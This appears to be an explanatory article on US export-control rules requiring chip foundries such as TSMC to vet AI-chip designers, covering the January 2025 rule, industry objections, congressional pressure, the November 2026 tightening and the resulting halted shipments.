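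TSMC ships the first batch on 10 December 2026. The start-up is authorized because of where it is based and because it agreed to the reporting. Its founders use a public email service and the order looks large for 20 people, so TSMC has two "yes" answers to resolve. It checks the Dutch company register and the start-up's contract with a camera maker. The datasheet then overcomes the presumption, and the dies can go to Malaysia without a licence. TSMC includes the sale in its report for November to January, which it should send by 28 February to be safe.

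The second batch is part of the same order, but TSMC ships it on 1 March 2027. The foundry has to apply the test when it ships, so the order date doesn't matter. If the start-up applied for approved status on 15 December, it is authorized until 13 June, and the second batch is treated the same way as the first.

If the start-up never applied, TSMC can no longer rely on the datasheet, and the Malaysian packager cannot attest to the transistor count. TSMC must then treat the dies as 3A090.a chips, which have needed a licence for export to Malaysia since November 2026. The licence exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing is not available, because the start-up is neither approved nor authorized.

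The start-up could instead have TSMC or an approved company such as ASE package the chip, since its 20 billion transistors are below the 30 billion limit. The November 2026 rule narrowed this option for designers in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips, but the Netherlands isn't one of them. The start-up could also use an unlisted packager in Taiwan or the Netherlands. The presumption would still apply, but BIS has withdrawn the worldwide licence requirement, so TSMC would apparently need no licence for either destination.

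## Reception and tightening, January 2025 to December 2026

Chip companies complained mainly that the January 2025 rule covered too many harmless chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, sent BIS its comments on 14 March 2025. It asked for exemptions, clearer definitions and published answers to technical questions, but it accepted that export controls are necessary and did not ask BIS to withdraw the rule. It also asked the new Trump administration to review whether earlier chip controls had worked and how far foreign customers were replacing US technology to avoid those controls.

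### What the industry wanted changed

The association's broadest request was an exemption for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, a third of the rule's basic limit. It argued that such chips are unlikely to be useful for training AI models, but BIS's concern about repackaging applies to small chips too.

The arithmetic supports BIS's position. The 250 mm² die in the earlier example has a total processing performance of 1,600 with 22.5 billion transistors. A smaller die of the same design, with just under ten billion, would have about 710. Three of those in one package would reach about 2,130 at the same performance density of 6.4, which is enough for 3A090.a. The association seems to have expected this objection, because it also offered a narrower exemption that would not cover chips with high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent capability, such as a direct connection between dies.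 That version looks fairly safe and would probably have covered many simple chips for televisions and cars.

The association also wanted BIS to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. It pointed out that each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has cut the wafer, but this doesn't address BIS's worry about what happens to the dies afterwards. A better argument is that a foundry typically makes only a few hundred dies of each design this way. As a fallback, the association proposed a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer on each shared run. Six hundred dies would make 300 dual-die processors, while TSMC's dies for Sophgo could have made about a million. However, a customer could get around the cap by booking several runs.

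The request about test chips was stronger because these chips involve no customer who could misstate what they do. Foundries make them to check their own manufacturing processes, and sometimes send them to an OSAT company to be packaged and returned.

The association also objected that an approved OSAT company may have to attest to a package it has not yet assembled. It said the company could not do so accurately and asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved OSAT companies. BIS would have lost little by agreeing, because it had already vetted these companies and they have to apply the presumption themselves when they ship the finished chip.

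Three smaller requests were about definitions:

- BIS should leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. Designers add these non-working structures so that etching and polishing act evenly across the die.
- BIS should treat subsidiaries of approved companies as approved. Failing that, an approved parent should be able to attest for its packaging site in a D:5 country.
- BIS should accept only companies that package chips, and not companies that only test them, as approved OSAT companies, because a tester can't verify how many transistors a package contains.

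BIS adopted none of these changes when it amended Note 1 in April 2026.

### A lawyer's view of compliance

Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas looked at the rule from the companies' side in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They thought the rule reached further than the industry had expected, since a chip too weak to count as an AI chip could still be refused export if nobody could provide an acceptable attestation. They also thought the rule most burdened foundries, which must collect designers' information, check it and report it to BIS.

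The Bureau of Industry and Security had presented the same duties as a way to help foundries and OSAT companies comply. Both descriptions are fair. A fixed transistor limit is easier to apply than a judgement about a customer's honesty, but a foundry has to apply it to far more orders than Red Flag 19 covered.

Lin and Harithas doubted that BIS had the capacity to enforce all the rules it had just published. Most of their examples concern the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which set national quotas for AI chips that BIS would have had to track. They were more positive about the foundry rule and judged that the risk of designers misclassifying their chips was "greatly reduced".

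Their advice to Chinese designers, which turned out to matter more, was to move packaging to approved OSAT companies outside China. CSIS recommended this because the designers could not become approved or authorized themselves, while the OSAT companies could attest to the transistor count. The original rule allowed this. Lin and Harithas also cited reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders to packaging plants in China, even those belonging to approved companies. The rule did not require that, so TSMC was apparently already more cautious than BIS.

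### The missing licence requirement

The foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for its worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The announcement did not repeal that rule, so a foundry that shipped an unverified chip without a licence was relying on BIS to honour the announcement. BIS evidently regarded the foundry rule itself as still in force, since in April 2026 it extended the deadline for authorized designers.

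The doubt also affected older controls. Morrison Foerster noted that it was unclear after May 2025 whether parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that had codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance were still valid. The most sensitive case was an AI chip sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country such as Malaysia. If only the worldwide requirement covered such a sale, and BIS was not enforcing it, the subsidiary might be able to buy the chip freely.

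BIS answered on 31 May 2026 with guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) listed Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350x among the chips covered, and cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. The article described a possible 18-month gap, which seems too long because the guidance came about a year after the May 2025 announcement and less than 17 months after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule.

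### Pressure from Congress

The guidance dealt with finished AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that front companies for Chinese firms might still order custom chips from a foundry such as TSMC, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

On 8 June 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, wrote to BIS director Jeffrey Kessler, asking BIS to deal directly with overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms that order custom chips. They said leaving this gap open would "substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to advanced computing.

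A subsidiary could use this gap without lying about its owner. It could order a die with 25 billion transistors, which was under the limit, and have TSMC package it outside China. The senators may have overstated how much this undermined the other controls, since the transistor limit still blocked the largest AI processors. But chips under the limit can still be useful for AI, particularly in large numbers.

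In August 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, called on the government to enforce the foundry rule. The aim, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, was to make sure "chipmakers conduct adequate due diligence on their customers". The rule had been in effect for 19 months by then, so the demand suggests doubt in Congress about whether BIS was applying it.

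### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its next interim final rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the term an executive order now prescribes for AI.) The press release covers only remote access to computing power and does not mention foundries.

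The rule requires a licence to send AI chips to a data centre in any country if the sender knows it will provide computing power with a combined total processing performance above 12 million to companies based or ultimately owned in Macau or a D:5 country. This is equivalent to 2,500 chips at the 4800 threshold.

The foundry changes are shorter but may affect more products. Some designers' manufacturers can no longer overcome the presumption with a transistor count, whether the count comes from the foundry or from an approved OSAT company. 이 reported that the change covers any designer located in one of these places, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there:

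- Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia. D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns.
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

For these designers, only approved or authorized status still works. The table combines the new restriction with the January 2025 conditions for each status.

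| Where the designer or its ultimate parent is based | Can the designer's own figures overcome the presumption? | Can a transistor count? |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau or another D:5 country | No | No |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Only if the designer is approved | No |
| Another D:1 or D:4 country | Only if the designer is approved | No |
| Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5 | If the designer is approved or authorized | Yes |
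| Elsewhere | Only if the designer is approved | Yes |

A Dutch designer with a Malaysian parent, for example, can no longer use the transistor count but can still be authorized, because only a parent in Macau or a D:5 country rules out authorization.

BIS said the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that want to use advanced chip production in third countries. The location test also partly addresses McGuire's point about front companies. A Singaporean company can hide its Chinese owner, but it can't easily hide that it is in Singapore, so it can no longer rely on the transistor count even if its owner stays hidden. A front company in an unlisted country would still have to be detected.

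A chip's transistor count makes no difference. If a Chinese company designs a television chip with two billion transistors on a 16-nanometre process, the foundry must now treat it as an AI chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association had requested an exemption for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which would have covered this one.

In another respect the rule is looser than its predecessor, because it removes the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing. This ends most of the legal doubt. A licence is now required for AI chips going to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and the five added ones, and for companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. An independent Malaysian designer could therefore apparently have its chips made and packaged in Taiwan and sold to a German customer without a licence, even though the presumption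 applies, but it would need one to ship them to Malaysia. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from the requirement for the five added countries if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions.

Morrison Foerster noted that BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips. Chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore remain subject to the EAR wherever they go, even when a shipment needs no licence.

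Foundries had only a few days to adjust. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments in transit got a conditional 30-day grace period. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Halted orders at TSMC and Samsung

TSMC told its staff to halt affected orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed people. They said TSMC's guidance generally limits affected Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometre chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The presumption does not cover ordinary planar chips at those older nodes, so the packaging condition looks like TSMC's own precaution. In public, TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable and that it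 does not comment on market rumours.

Under the guidance, staff should also look more closely at customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes. These checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan as well as Southeast Asia, so TSMC is not relying on the list of five countries to find front companies.

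A separate unnamed source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. The claim is plausible even though the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC two years earlier to stop shipping AI chips of this class to China, because a small enough 7-nanometre chip could pass the January 2025 rule's transistor-count test. If the source is right, the designers may not have broken any rule, and the November change closed a route that BIS had created.

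Samsung has also stopped some shipments. The Financial Times reported that Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers they would hold certain chips until the US government granted licences. The report, summarised in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), named Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's parent ByteDance as Samsung customers. Samsung had not halted all the chips it makes for them, and the scale of the halt is unconfirmed.

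The effects go well beyond AI chips. An unnamed industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected the US government to license chips for consumer phones, but warned that the wait could seriously disrupt production. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, also listed television and car chips among the products at risk, and noted that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old.

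InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Nikkei Asia report, says TSMC was holding some orders from both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked them against the new requirements. The delays may be short for non-Chinese designers, since many of them can still use one of the remaining routes.

### Responses in Asia

The Straits Times reported that China warned the United States of retaliation over the new AI chip restrictions. Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, by contrast, said his country could facilitate US checks on how AI chips are used and would not allow anyone to circumvent export controls. Singapore has a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS threatened to impose import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system on countries that tolerate evasion of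 the rule.

In South Korea, there was reported concern that Samsung's foundry and the country's packaging companies would lose business. The design firms that relied on transistor counts were mostly small and medium-sized and lacked approved status. Korean packagers can still work for these customers, but their transistor counts no longer help if the designer is Chinese or from another restricted place.

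The Korean packagers' approved status has few uses until the end of 2026, because most designers in Taiwan and allied countries can still be authorized without a transistor count. It could become more useful in 2027, when designers there who have not applied for approved status will have to rely on a count.
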